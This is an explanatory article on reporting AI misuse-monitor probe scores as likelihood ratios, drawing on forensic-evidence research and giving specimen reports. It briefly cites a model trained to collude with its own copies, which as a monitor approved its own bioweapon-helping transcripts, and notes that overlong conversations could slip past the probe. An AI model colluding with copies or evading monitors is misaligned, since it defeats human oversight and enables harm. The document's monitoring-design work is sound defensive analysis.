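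The loss may not matter for the immediate decision, because the cost-based threshold gives the same decision as the full LR if the costs and base rate are right and there is only one action to consider. It matters when someone later combines the alarm with other information, or has to reassess old alarms because the base rate has changed.

A program can apply a threshold before the next words reach the user, and an auditor can reapply it to stored scores to confirm that the system followed its rule. Customers with the same score get the same treatment. Kramár and colleagues considered policies that choose at random between two pairs of thresholds, which can be the best way to meet an exact cost target, but they point out that an attacker could resubmit a request until it got through.

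More elaborate rules don't always do better than a single threshold. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold with sequential tests that fit a separate statistical model at each step of a model's output. They used external classifiers to score maths solutions and potentially harmful conversations. The sequential tests sometimes caught more failures, but the single threshold raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the incorrect maths solutions. The quality of the score mattered more than the rule. When the researchers scored the maths solutions with the model's own word probabilities instead of the classifier, detection at an FPR of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

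An operator can keep these advantages and lose little information by acting on the threshold and storing the score, the LR, the threshold and the probe's version with each decision. A reviewer can later see whether the conversation scored just above the threshold or far above it.

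## How people understand statements of evidential strength

A stored likelihood ratio (LR) helps a reviewer only if the reviewer gives it the right weight. Psychologists have studied this mostly with mock jurors, who read about a crime and an expert's findings and then judge the suspect's guilt. The jurors usually gave LRs far less weight than Bayes' rule requires, and no wording has reliably fixed that.

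### Four formats

The conversation that scored 2.8 in the running example could be described to a reviewer in four ways.

| Format | Statement |
|---|---|
| Numerical LR | A score of 2.8 is 49 times as probable if the conversation is misuse as it is if it is not. |
| Random-match probability (nearest equivalent) | About 1 harmless conversation in 400 scores 2.8 or higher. |
| Verbal scale | The score provides moderate support for misuse over no misuse. |
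| Error rates of past decisions | In tests, the probe raised an alarm on 75 of 100 misuse conversations and 1 of 100 harmless ones. |

DNA experts often report a random-match probability, which is the chance that someone picked at random would match the evidence. Its reciprocal equals the LR only when the true source is certain to match, because the numerator of the LR is then 1. Misuse conversations don't all get the same score, so the numerator here is less than 1, and a reader who turned "1 in 400" into an LR of 400 would overstate this evidence about eightfold.

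A verbal scale assigns a phrase to each range of LRs. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives the scale below, based on a European guideline. The last column shows what each range means for a conversation picked at random from the example's traffic, where 1 in 10,000 conversations is misuse.

| LR | Support for H1 over H2 | Probability of misuse |
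|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | None for either | 0.005% to 0.02% |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 0.02% to 0.1% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 0.1% to 1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | 1% to 9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | 9% to 50% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | 50% to 99% |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong | Over 99% |

A conversation with "strong support" for misuse is therefore still probably harmless. The range of likelihood ratios (LRs) assigned to each phrase is arbitrary, and other scales use different phrases and boundaries. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* advises experts to put the number first and says the phrase is unnecessary for anyone who understands LRs.

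Experts can also choose phrases that are too strong for their evidence. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) reanalysed tests in which face examiners compared pairs of photographs, and calculated a likelihood ratio (LR) for each pair from the spread of examiners' answers. In one test of 20 pairs, the highest LR was about 27, yet 30 of the 57 examiners had chosen "strong support" for that pair, a phrase that some guidelines reserve for LRs of 1,000 or more. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because only eight of the pairs showed different people and the organisers had chosen pairs partly for their difficulty.

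### Measuring what a reader understood

To find out how much weight someone gave the evidence, researchers ask for their odds before and after they see it, then divide:

effective LR = posterior odds / prior odds

Suppose a reviewer puts the odds of misuse at 1 to 100, reads that the LR is 49, and revises the odds to 1 to 10. The effective LR is 10. Using the full 49 would have given odds of about 1 to 2.

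Morrison and colleagues concentrate on three tests of understanding:

- **Sensitivity:** readers give more weight to stronger evidence.
- **Orthodoxy:** the effective LR is equal or close to the LR that the expert presented.
- **Coherence:** readers avoid logical errors, such as the prosecutor's fallacy of treating the LR as the posterior odds.

The response format can distort the results. If people can give only whole percentages from 1 to 99, the largest possible effective LR is 9,801, so nobody can show that they have fully accepted an LR of a million.

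### What the review found

The review covers 17 papers that showed people numerical likelihood ratios, sometimes alongside other formats. Eleven tested sensitivity, and in most of those, readers gave stronger evidence more weight.

But most of these studies compared only two LRs. The three experiments with more values suggest that the weight readers give an LR may rise in a single jump. In one, an LR of 450 had more effect than 4.5, but 495,000 had no more effect than 450. In another, readers gave about the same weight to 5 and 55, and more weight to 550, 5,500 and 550,000, which they also treated about the same. Morrison and colleagues hypothesize that the jump comes somewhere between 100 and 450, and recommend testing this with at least two values on each side.

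If they are right, a reviewer would treat scores of 2.33 and 3 in the running example alike, although their LRs are 12 and 90. The same reviewer might react quite differently to LRs of 90 and 500, even though these are proportionally closer.

Readers did much worse on orthodoxy. In eight of the nine papers that tested it, average effective LRs were always weaker than the LRs presented. An LR of one million often produced a median effective LR below 10. When the evidence had an LR of 100, the median effective LR was below 10 whether readers saw the number, a random-match probability of 1 in 100 or a verbal phrase. The ninth paper may be an exception, but Morrison and colleagues found its answer scales inconsistent and could not see how its effective LRs had been calculated.

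Results on coherence depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment, 93% of people who had seen a numerical LR failed to reject a statement containing the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 84% for verbal phrases and 74% for random-match probabilities. Far fewer people commit the fallacy without prompting. In Nance and Morris's experiment, only 2% of those given a random-match probability and 8% of those given an LR gave the answer that the fallacy would produce. Many people in the first experiment may have agreed with the statement just because it looked like the testimony they had read.

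No format was clearly best. Morrison and colleagues still recommend that future research concentrate on numerical likelihood ratios, because a random-match probability doesn't suit most kinds of evidence and a phrase has no meaning without the numbers behind it. Format may also matter less in a complete report than in a short extract. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes a study by Bali and Martire in which people read a complete expert report. The format of its conclusion did not significantly affect how they assessed it.

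### The weak-evidence effect

A phrase can also move readers in the wrong direction. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial with expert evidence against the defendant. Some read a numerical LR and others the matching phrase. Perkins explains in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* that the evidence was a shoe mark and that an LR of 4.5 was expressed as "weak or limited" support.

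Readers who saw the number 4.5 became slightly more convinced of the defendant's guilt, as they should have. Those who saw "weak or limited" support for guilt became less convinced than they had been before reading any expert evidence, which Martire and colleagues call the weak-evidence effect. In a second experiment with 411 people, the effect appeared for evidence against the defendant but not for evidence in his favour. The researchers think it occurs because a reader who expects the prosecution's expert to have something substantial may take "weak support" as a sign that the case is poor.

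A later experiment by Martire's team, which Morrison and colleagues include in their review, measured how many people made the error in each format.

| Format | Readers who treated weak support as evidence against guilt |
|---|---|
| Verbal phrase alone | 64% |
| Position marked on a line | 38% |
| Verbal phrase with the full scale | 32% |
| Numerical LR | 13% |

Showing readers the whole scale halved the error, probably because they could see that "weak" was still on the incriminating side. Giving them only the number reduced the error further.

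This matters for probes because many correct LRs are small. An alarm in the running example has an LR of about 8 when the alternative is legitimate security work. On the verbal scale that is "weak support" for misuse, and a reviewer who reads only that phrase could become less suspicious than if the probe had raised no alarm.

### Does an explanation help?

Most experiments gave people an LR without explaining it. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed participants a video of an expert who gave an LR of 30 or 3,000 for a comparison of voice recordings. For some participants, the expert also explained what an LR means and how to use it to update odds.

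Seven of the 232 people who heard the explanation (3.0%) updated their odds as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not (0.7%). These counts exclude apparently correct answers from people who began with even odds, because for them the prosecutor's fallacy gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Of those who heard the explanation, 13% gave answers consistent with the fallacy, compared with 17% of those who did not. Both differences could be due to chance.

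The researchers acknowledge two flaws in the explanation. Its worked example used an LR of 4 instead of the one in the case, and it began with prior odds of 1, which may have taught people that the LR and the posterior odds are the same thing. A better explanation might work, but the result gives little reason to assume that a paragraph on Bayes' rule will make reviewers use it.

Doing part of the calculation for readers hasn't clearly helped either. When Nance and Morris presented an LR of 25, the median effective LR was between 4.5 and 9.0. When they added a chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones, the median was between 4.1 and 5.4. Morrison and colleagues think a chart of odds would show more clearly that the LR is a multiplier, but none of the studies they reviewed had used one.

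### Reporting past errors instead

Some psychologists would drop the LR and instead tell readers how often similar decisions have been right. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) tested both approaches on 738 people, who read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Half saw one of five LRs, from 5 to at least 550,000. The others read that the examiner had declared a match, and that in tests examiners had been right 50%, 63%, 75%, 88% or 99% of the time. In the 99% version, examiners had declared a match for 99 of 100 matching pairs and 1 of 100 non-matching pairs.

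Belief that the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with accuracy than with the likelihood ratio (LR). Belief in his guilt rose with accuracy but did not change significantly with the LR. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that error rates are easier to use.

The comparison isn't fair, as the researchers partly acknowledge. A match from an examiner who is right 50% of the time is no evidence, so its LR is 1. If the errors are evenly split, the other accuracy levels correspond to LRs of 1.7, 3, 7 and 99. The group shown error rates therefore saw evidence ranging from worthless to fairly strong, while the other group saw nothing weaker than an LR of 5. The steeper rise in the first group may be largely due to readers recognising that an examiner who is right half the time is useless. Even so, that group responded more to a change from 1 to 99 than the other did to a change from 5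 to 550,000, which suggests that error rates are at least easier to grasp.

In a second experiment, with 499 people, those shown only an LR of 5.5 million gave an average probability of 84% that the print was the defendant's. The average was 66% among people who also learned that examiners were right only 63% of the time, and 63% among those who saw that accuracy figure without the LR. People given both figures almost ignored the LR, and they were right to, because if examiners wrongly declare a match in 37% of non-matching pairs, a declared match can't be millions of times more probable when the prints share a source than when they don't.

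Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, found something closer to the opposite when they gave 900 people a mock robbery trial and included error rates in some of the jury instructions. The error rates reduced guilty verdicts when a fingerprint expert had claimed a definite identification, but not when the expert had given a likelihood ratio. How the error rate is presented may explain part of the conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues described the tests behind their figures, and point out that an older study that mentioned an error rate only briefly also found no effect on verdicts.

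The error-rate format describes a probe's alarms in general, so it does not show how far a particular score was above the threshold. Its equal groups of 100 can also lead readers to think that half of all conversations are misuse, in which case almost every alarm would be correct.

### Are readers sensibly discounting the expert?

A reader can understand the expert's figure and still have a low effective LR. The figure may cover only coincidental matches, while the reader also allows for a laboratory mistake or planted evidence. In the video experiment, people who had a higher opinion of the testimony gave it more weight. In seven of the 17 papers, the question was about guilt instead of the source of the evidence, and a juror can accept that a fingerprint is the defendant's without concluding that he committed the crime.

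Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, asked 541 people how likely a false match was through coincidence, laboratory error or a frame-up. They calculated how far each person's answers should have shifted that person's belief in guilt. The actual shifts were consistent with the calculation for DNA evidence, but people gave shoeprint evidence less weight than their own answers implied.

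A simple calculation shows how much discounting could explain. If the true source is certain to match and the reader believes that an error would produce a false match with probability e, then

effective LR ≈ 1 / (1/LR + e)

If false matches happen 1% of the time (e = 1%), a likelihood ratio (LR) of a million shrinks to an effective LR of about 100, as does an LR of 495,000, while an LR of 450 shrinks to 82. Readers who treated 450 and 495,000 alike may therefore have been reasonable. But to reduce an LR of a million to below 10, a reader must believe that false matches happen more than 10% of the time. Some readers may believe that about fingerprints or shoeprints, but it is a very pessimistic error rate for DNA evidence.

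Discounting also doesn't explain the jump between LRs of 55 and 550. If e is 10%, LRs of 5, 55 and 550 should shrink to 3.3, 8.5 and 9.8, so most of the change should come between 5 and 55. Readers instead gave 5 and 55 about the same weight, and gave 550 more. Discounting doesn't explain why "weak support" for guilt would lower belief in guilt, either. Sensible doubt probably accounts for much of the flat response to very large LRs, while the errors with small LRs look more like misunderstanding.

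The denominator of a probe's measured likelihood ratio (LR) already includes its false alarms, so a reviewer who discounts the LR because "the probe is sometimes wrong" counts the same errors twice. Discounting is reasonable for problems that the validation did not cover, such as a change in traffic since calibration.

### People who work with alarms

Jurors see one expert's evidence in one case, but a reviewer may see hundreds of alarms a week, most of them false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects performance. In the experiment, 51 university volunteers each decided whether to escalate each of 50 security alarms. Every alarm showed a user logging in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

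| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| All decisions that were correct (average) | 75% | 76% |

The share of escalations that were real fell from 80% to 33% mostly because the second group saw 7 real attacks instead of 25, rather than because of alarm fatigue. The first group escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had been equally accurate, only about 40% of its escalations would have been real. The second group was slower, but not clearly worse at the task.

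An hour-long experiment with students is weak evidence about a team that has read false alarms for months. A false-alarm share of 86% is also low for a monitor of rare misuse. In the running example, 99.3% of alarms are false. The paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock with malicious emails, in which people became worse at spotting real threats only when 99% of the alarms were false.

Other experiments it cites show how people under-use unreliable alarms. Operators told that a system is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time tend to act on a similar share of its alarms. If they cannot check the alarms, they drift towards obeying all or ignoring all of them. Misuse reviewers can check an alarm by reading the transcript, which should help. However, practice on a realistic mix of cases may not be the best training. In one cited study, people trained on a set in which 52% of alarms were real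 later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on a set in which 12% were real.

Over-reliance is the opposite danger. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and majority votes of human raters were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human votes were right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

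The researchers then gave the raters ten forms of AI assistance. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they made better use of its help, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. As raters gained practice, however, this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

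These raters were crowd workers, not professional fact-checkers. But a probe score resembles the kind of help that caused over-reliance, since it is a verdict without supporting evidence. A brief search found no study of reviewers shown activation-probe output, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

### From jurors to trained reviewers

Trained reviewers probably make some of the same errors. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports four experiments in which people averaged and multiplied probabilities. They were more accurate with numbers than with words such as "likely", and so were intelligence analysts. Combining prior odds with a likelihood ratio is multiplication, so trained reviewers are also likely to do better with numbers than with phrases.

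Experience seems to make people less likely to accept the prosecutor's fallacy, though even professionals sometimes do. In one study from the review, participants judged extracts from real trials. Forensic-medicine students accepted statements containing the fallacy 69% of the time, forensic-science students 32%, and criminal-justice professionals 15%.

Unlike jurors, reviewers can also know the base rate, practise on cases with known answers, and let software do the multiplication. They have no reason to read "weak support" as a sign that a prosecutor has a poor case, so the weak-evidence effect may be smaller for them, but no one has tested this. The jump between 100 and 450 is still a hypothesis, even for jurors.

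An operator can measure its own reviewers' effective LRs. Following the methods that Morrison and colleagues recommend, it would ask each reviewer for the odds of misuse before and after seeing the LR, start from odds far from even, and include at least two LRs below 100 and two above 450. It would also ask what the odds would be if the reviewer took the LR at face value. Reviewers who calculate those odds correctly but hold lower odds themselves are discounting the probe, and the operator should find out why. Those who get them wrong need help with the calculation.

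## Writing the report for a reviewer

Forensic guidance makes the expert responsible for the likelihood ratio (LR) and the court responsible for the prior odds. Under the same division in AI monitoring, the probe's operator would supply the LR and its validation results, and the reviewer would supply the prior odds.

### Why forensic guidance divides the work

In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline for reports that assess the strength of evidence. According to the guideline, experts should give the probability of their findings under each hypothesis, and never the probability of a hypothesis given the findings. Calculating the probability of a hypothesis requires prior odds, which depend on witnesses, alibis and other evidence that the expert may not have seen, and deciding whether someone is guilty is the court's job.

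Some lawyers object that even LRs "usurp the jury's function" and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci quotes them in *Algorithms on Trial* and replies that they misunderstand both the expert's role and the presumption.

Several of ENFSI's other rules apply to probes. Experts should choose the hypotheses that matter most in the case, even if others would produce a larger LR. The guideline warns that "he has nothing to do with it" may be the alternative that makes the evidence look strongest. For a conversation about network security, the alternative "this is ordinary harmless traffic" has the same effect. An expert who has no alternative hypothesis should say that the strength of the findings can't be assessed. A report that describes the strength in words must also indicate the LR's order of magnitude. According to *Current state*, British rules are looser and sometimes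 allow a purely verbal assessment.

Part 4 of ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers opinions based on human judgement and on statistical models. Laboratories must document their methods and record any departures from them, and validation studies should support the methods. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* describes the standard as setting out the LR approach, though the standard also has clauses on categorical opinions. According to the *addendum to response to EA-4-23* (2025), European accreditation guidance now refers forensic laboratories to the standard.

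The US Justice Department's Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports mostly lists what examiners must not say. For example, they may not claim a zero error rate or cite the number of examinations they have performed as a measure of their accuracy. But a fingerprint examiner may still report a "source identification", which, in ENFSI's view, goes beyond assessing the findings. An operator who copied only the prohibitions could likewise write "misuse identified".

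### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, accept that the prior odds belong to the decision-maker, but argue that the LR does too. They contrast two equations:

reader's posterior odds = reader's prior odds × reader's LR

reader's posterior odds = reader's prior odds × expert's LR

Bayesian theory is a set of rules for keeping one person's beliefs consistent. It supports the first equation but not the second, which replaces one of the reader's beliefs with someone else's.

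Two people can reasonably disagree about an LR because H2 usually covers several possibilities. In the running example, a harmless conversation may be ordinary traffic or legitimate security work, so

P(score | H2) = w₁ × P(score | ordinary) + w₂ × P(score | security work)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of each kind of conversation if H2 is true. With the traffic's actual mix of 99% and 1%, a score of 3 has an LR of 90. A reviewer who has glanced at the transcript might think that, if it is harmless, the two kinds are equally likely, which gives an LR of about 14. Both LRs are correct for the weights used.

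The LR also depends on modelling choices. Lund and Iyer use a textbook example in which smoothing the same data on the refractive index of glass fragments in three ways gave LRs of 196, 184 and 72. They recommend that experts state in advance which models they would accept as consistent with the data, then report the highest and lowest LRs that those models can produce. Repeating this under stricter and looser assumptions gives a set of ranges that they call an uncertainty pyramid.

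A test of the method on simulated fingerprints used 10,000 comparison scores from matching fingers and 100,000 from different fingers. The highest score from different fingers was 36. For a score of 37, the data put no upper limit on the LR, so any finite figure would have depended on the choice of model. Very high probe scores raise the same problem, which is a good reason to state the cap in the report.

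Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, called this a "straw man argument". They agreed that jurors must form their own LRs and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever suggested otherwise. In court, the expert explains the hypotheses, data, methods and validation behind the LR, and the other side's lawyers challenge them. The jurors can then accept, reject or adapt the LR. Gittelson and colleagues considered sensitivity analysis good practice, but argued that an LR describes someone's state of knowledge, so there is no true LR from which the expert's figure could deviate. Morrison and Enzinger, who believe that a true LR exists, reject both sides' reliance on personal probabilities.

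Lund and Iyer, the original critics, answered with quotations in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024). One comes from a 2016 textbook by Robertson, Vignaux and Berger, who suggest that an expert tell the jury that whatever the odds on the other evidence, "my evidence makes them R times higher". Robertson and Berger also co-wrote the 2018 reply. An expert who says this is asking jurors to multiply their odds by the expert's number, even if jurors remain free to refuse.

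Gittelson and colleagues make a stronger case about what happens in a contested trial, where an opposing lawyer can question the LR. But a misuse reviewer works through a queue of alarms without an opposing lawyer, so the written report has to include what a good cross-examination would have brought out, including how the LR changes under a different H2 or a different method of calculation.

### Using validation data to form an LR

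Lund and Iyer's later paper shows how a reader could form an LR without adopting the expert's. In their fictional example, a fingerprint examiner, Bert, tells the reader, Alice, that two prints come from the same finger. She knows nothing about Bert's record and assumes only that he has some ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones. Her LR for his statement is 4.

Bert then shows Alice his test results. He had declared an identification in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of matching prints and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching ones. Alice's LR rises to 358, which is lower than the ratio of the two observed rates, 418, because she allows for the uncertainty in a rate based on only six errors. In another version, Bert claims an LR of a billion but provides no test results, and Alice's LR is only about 2. Her LRs in both versions depend on starting beliefs that Lund and Iyer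 chose for illustration, but with enough test data her LR approaches the ratio of the observed rates.

A reviewer can do a simpler version of this for a probe's alarm. If the reviewer initially considers every true positive rate and every false positive rate equally plausible, then after k alarms in n test cases of one kind, the probability of an alarm in the next case of that kind is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The reviewer's LR is this probability for misuse cases divided by the same probability for harmless cases.

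| Alarms on misuse | Alarms on harmless cases | Calculation | Reviewer's LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test data | No test data | (1/2) / (1/2) | 1 |
| 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | (16/22) / (1/22) | 16 |
| 225 of 300 | 200 of 20,000 | (226/302) / (201/20,002) | 74 |

Dividing the observed rates in the second row would give an infinite LR. The last row is close to the operator's figure of 75, so with this much data, a reviewer who trusts the operator and one who estimates the LR independently will reach almost the same answer.

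Test results can also correct a misleading label. In one study that Lund and Iyer cite, firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" for 11 of 1,090 pairs of cartridge cases from the same gun and 735 of 2,180 pairs from different guns. An "inconclusive" answer therefore had an LR of about 1/33 for the same gun, which is fairly strong evidence that the cases came from different guns, even though the word sounds neutral. A probe's "uncertain" category could be just as informative.

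Lund and Iyer recommend publishing a table with one row for each test, describing its circumstances and result. If an operator did this, a reviewer handling a security conversation could count only the security cases.

### Should the operator also report a posterior?

Outside the courts, some scientists also leave out prior probabilities. *Honey authenticity*, which proposes forensic-style reports for honey testing, rejects them because they are subjective and greatly affect the result. But an operator can measure the base rate by labelling a random sample of traffic, so this prior need not be just a personal opinion. The reviewer may be less able to estimate it, having seen mainly alarms and hardly any of the millions of conversations that didn't raise one.

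The main argument for reporting a posterior probability beside the LR is that a reviewer who sees only "90 times as probable" has to find the base rate and combine the two. Few people in the experiments on jurors combined them correctly. A reviewer who assumes even prior odds will conclude that misuse is 99% likely, when the probability for a random conversation with that score is 0.9%. Meester and Sjerps argued in 2004 that reports on DNA evidence should likewise show the effect of the prior odds.

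The main argument against printing only the 0.9% figure is that the reviewer isn't looking at a random conversation. If earlier evidence had already raised the probability of misuse to 10%, a score of 3 would raise it to 91%. A reviewer who saw only 0.9% could dismiss a serious case.

Base rates are also hard to measure when misuse is rare. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten cases, giving a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 cases per 10,000. The posterior for a score of 3 would then range from 0.4% to 1.6%. An operator who counted only the misuse the probe caught would underestimate the base rate by about a quarter, because the probe misses 25% of cases.

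A reviewer might also mistakenly use the share of true alarms in the review queue, 0.74% in the example, as the prior probability for each conversation. The alarm and the score of 3 come from the same measurement, so multiplying the queue's odds by 90 counts that measurement twice and gives a probability of 40% instead of 0.9%.

On balance, an operator with a measured base rate should report posteriors, because leaving them out invites a much larger error than including them with care. The following conditions reduce the risks:

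- The base rate comes from randomly chosen conversations, labelled by people who did not see the scores.
- The base rate and the LR use the same hypotheses and the same alarm unit.
- The LR appears separately, so that a reviewer with other information can start from different prior odds.
- A table shows posteriors for several base rates and marks the operator's estimate.
- The report names the information that the estimate leaves out, such as the account's history.

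An operator who can't meet the first two conditions can still show a table of posteriors, but shouldn't mark any row as the estimate.

### A specimen report

This report is for a conversation that scored 3 in the running example. The test counts match the example's assumptions, and the limits on language and length are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| H1 | The user asks for practical help with attacking a computer system, and the transcript indicates that the owner has not agreed. |
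| H2 | The conversation does not meet that description. The comparison cases are a random sample of harmless traffic, of which about 1% is legitimate security work. |
| Finding | The probe gave the whole conversation a score of 3.0. The alarm threshold is 2.33. |
| Strength of evidence | This score is about 90 times as probable under H1 as under H2 (LR = 90). If the only harmless explanation considered is legitimate security work, the LR is about 7. |
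| Cap | We do not report LRs above 300, because our data do not support them. The cap did not affect this result. |
| Validation | We tested the LRs on 300 misuse and 20,000 harmless conversations that we had not used for training or calibration. Cllr was 0.24, where 0 is perfect and 1 is uninformative. LRs between 10 and 100 showed no overall overstatement, with a margin of error of a factor of about 1.3. |
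| Check on the method | Counting only test cases that scored between 2.9 and 3.1, without fitting a curve, gives an LR of 89 (95% interval 49 to 162). |
| Error rates in testing | The probe raised an alarm on 225 of 300 misuse conversations and 200 of 20,000 harmless ones. In a separate sample of legitimate security work, it raised an alarm on 184 of 2,000. |
| Scores of 3 or more | 150 of 300 misuse conversations, 27 of 20,000 harmless ones and 46 of 2,000 from security work |
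| Known failure conditions | Legitimate security work often scores high. We have not tested languages other than English, conversations longer than 30,000 tokens, or users who are trying to evade the probe. |
| What the score does not show | Whether the user intended to carry out an attack or did so, which message produced the score, or whether misuse is more likely than not |
| Valid until | The expiry date, or the next change to the model or the probe if that comes first |

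The probability table follows.

| Probability of misuse before the score | Probability after a score of 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |
| **1 in 10,000 (our estimate for all traffic)** | **0.9%** |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

These rows use the LR of 90, so they don't apply once the reviewer narrows H2 to legitimate security work. For that comparison, prior odds of 1 to 100 and an LR of 7.4 give a probability of 6.9%.

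The report omits the details of the curve fitting and the individual test results. ENFSI keeps the data and working behind a report in a separate case file, and an operator can do the same with a linked file. The forensic anthropologists' guidance likewise advises experts to discuss significant limitations without listing every possible source of uncertainty.

### A bad report on the same conversation

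> We detected cyber misuse. The score from a fully validated probe, with an AUROC of 0.983 and a false positive rate of only 1%, is strong evidence of malicious intent. An analyst who checked the alert agreed. We recommend suspending the account.

Much of this is literally true, but almost every phrase would mislead a reviewer.

| Phrase | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Cyber misuse detected" | This treats misuse as certain. At the operator's base rate, the probability is 0.9%. |
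| "fully validated" | The reader learns nothing about the number of test cases, their source or the results. More testing can always reveal more. |
| "AUROC of 0.983" | This measures how well the probe ranks conversations and gives no strength for a score of 3. |
| "strong support" | An LR of 90 is "moderate" on ENFSI's scale. The phrase comes with no number and no alternative hypothesis. |
| "malicious intent" | H1 concerns a request in the transcript. Nobody labelled the test cases for intent. |
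| "only 1%" | The rate is 9.2% for legitimate security work, which may be the likeliest innocent explanation. The report also omits the 25% of misuse that the probe misses. |
| "an analyst … agreed" | The analyst already knew about the alert, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. |
| "We recommend suspending the account" | This depends on the other evidence and on the harm a mistake would do, and the probe measures neither. |

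The first fault is common in forensic reports too. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* points out that a categorical "identification" amounts to a posterior probability of 1. Aggadi and colleagues found face examiners making the mistake of choosing too strong a phrase.

### The version for an automated policy

A program that decides whether to block a reply needs the LR as a single number, without an interval or verbal phrase. A code can identify the pair of hypotheses that the LR compares.

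The operator should keep the base rate and the losses assigned to errors in the policy's settings, outside the probe's record. In forensic work, different people supply the LR and the prior odds, but here the operator supplies both. Keeping the figures separate is still useful because the operator can update the base rate without recalibrating the probe, and an auditor can see whether the base rate or the calibration changed.

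| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis pair and reference population | cyber-misuse-1, all-traffic | Prevents the policy from combining an LR with the wrong base rate |
| Score | 3.0 | Allows recalculation after recalibration |
| LR | 90 | Goes into the decision rule |
| Capped | No | Shows whether the LR is a calculated value or the cap |
| Model, probe and calibration versions | One identifier for each | Lets the program reject a mismatch |
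| Valid until | A date and time | Lets the program reject an expired LR |
| Status | Valid | Gives a reason if the LR is missing |

A human reviewer who reads that the probe is untested on long conversations can discount the score, but for a program, that limitation has to be a check that runs before the LR is used. If the conversation is too long, the LR field should be empty and the status field should contain the reason.

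An empty field should send the conversation to a second check that can handle it. The policy must not replace the empty field with an LR of 1, because a rule that blocks only when the LR exceeds 10 would let the reply through. Anyone could then avoid the probe by extending a conversation beyond the probe's tested range.

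## Combining a probe score with other evidence

A reviewer who receives a probe's likelihood ratio (LR) usually has other evidence too, such as the transcript, a second monitor's output or the account's history. Giving each item an LR and multiplying them all often counts the same information more than once.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

For two findings, A and B, the rules of probability give

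LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A)

The last term is P(B | A, H1) / P(B | A, H2), which compares how probable B is under each hypothesis in cases that already show A. If A and B are independent under H1 and also under H2, knowing A changes neither probability, so the last term is the LR of B. A reviewer can multiply the two separate LRs only in that case.

Suppose a conversation in the running example scores 3, which has an LR of 90, and a language model that reads the transcript gives a result with an LR of 20. If the two results are independent under each hypothesis, the joint LR is 1,800, and the probability of misuse at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is 15%. If the language model's result just repeats the probe's, it is equally probable under H1 and H2 once the probe's score is known. The last term is then 1, the joint LR stays at 90, and the probability of misuse is 0.9%.

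Multiplying the likelihood ratios (LRs) of two monitors overstates the evidence if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement across traffic as a whole is not a problem, because two good monitors will both give misuse high scores. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the invented probe, including the false positive rate (FPR) of 9.2% on legitimate security work, and the two err independently within each kind of conversation. Multiplying their overall FPRs of 1% gives 100 double false alarms per million harmless conversations. The true figure is about 181, and 84 of those come from the 1% of conversations that are security work. A double alarm therefore has an LR of about 3,100 instead of 5,625, and only 67 when misuse is compared with security work alone.

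A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it watches. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes a model that a team at FAR.AI trained to collude with copies of itself. As a monitor, the model judged nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always approved its own transcripts that helped with bioweapons, though no label showed which model had written them.

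### Estimating a joint ratio

Forensic scientists call the usual remedy fusion. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, give the formula:

ln LR = α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores from the systems. Logistic regression finds the weights, as it does for a single score, and the developer makes the same correction for the mix of cases. Every system must score the same labelled cases, because separate calibration sets can't show how the scores vary together.

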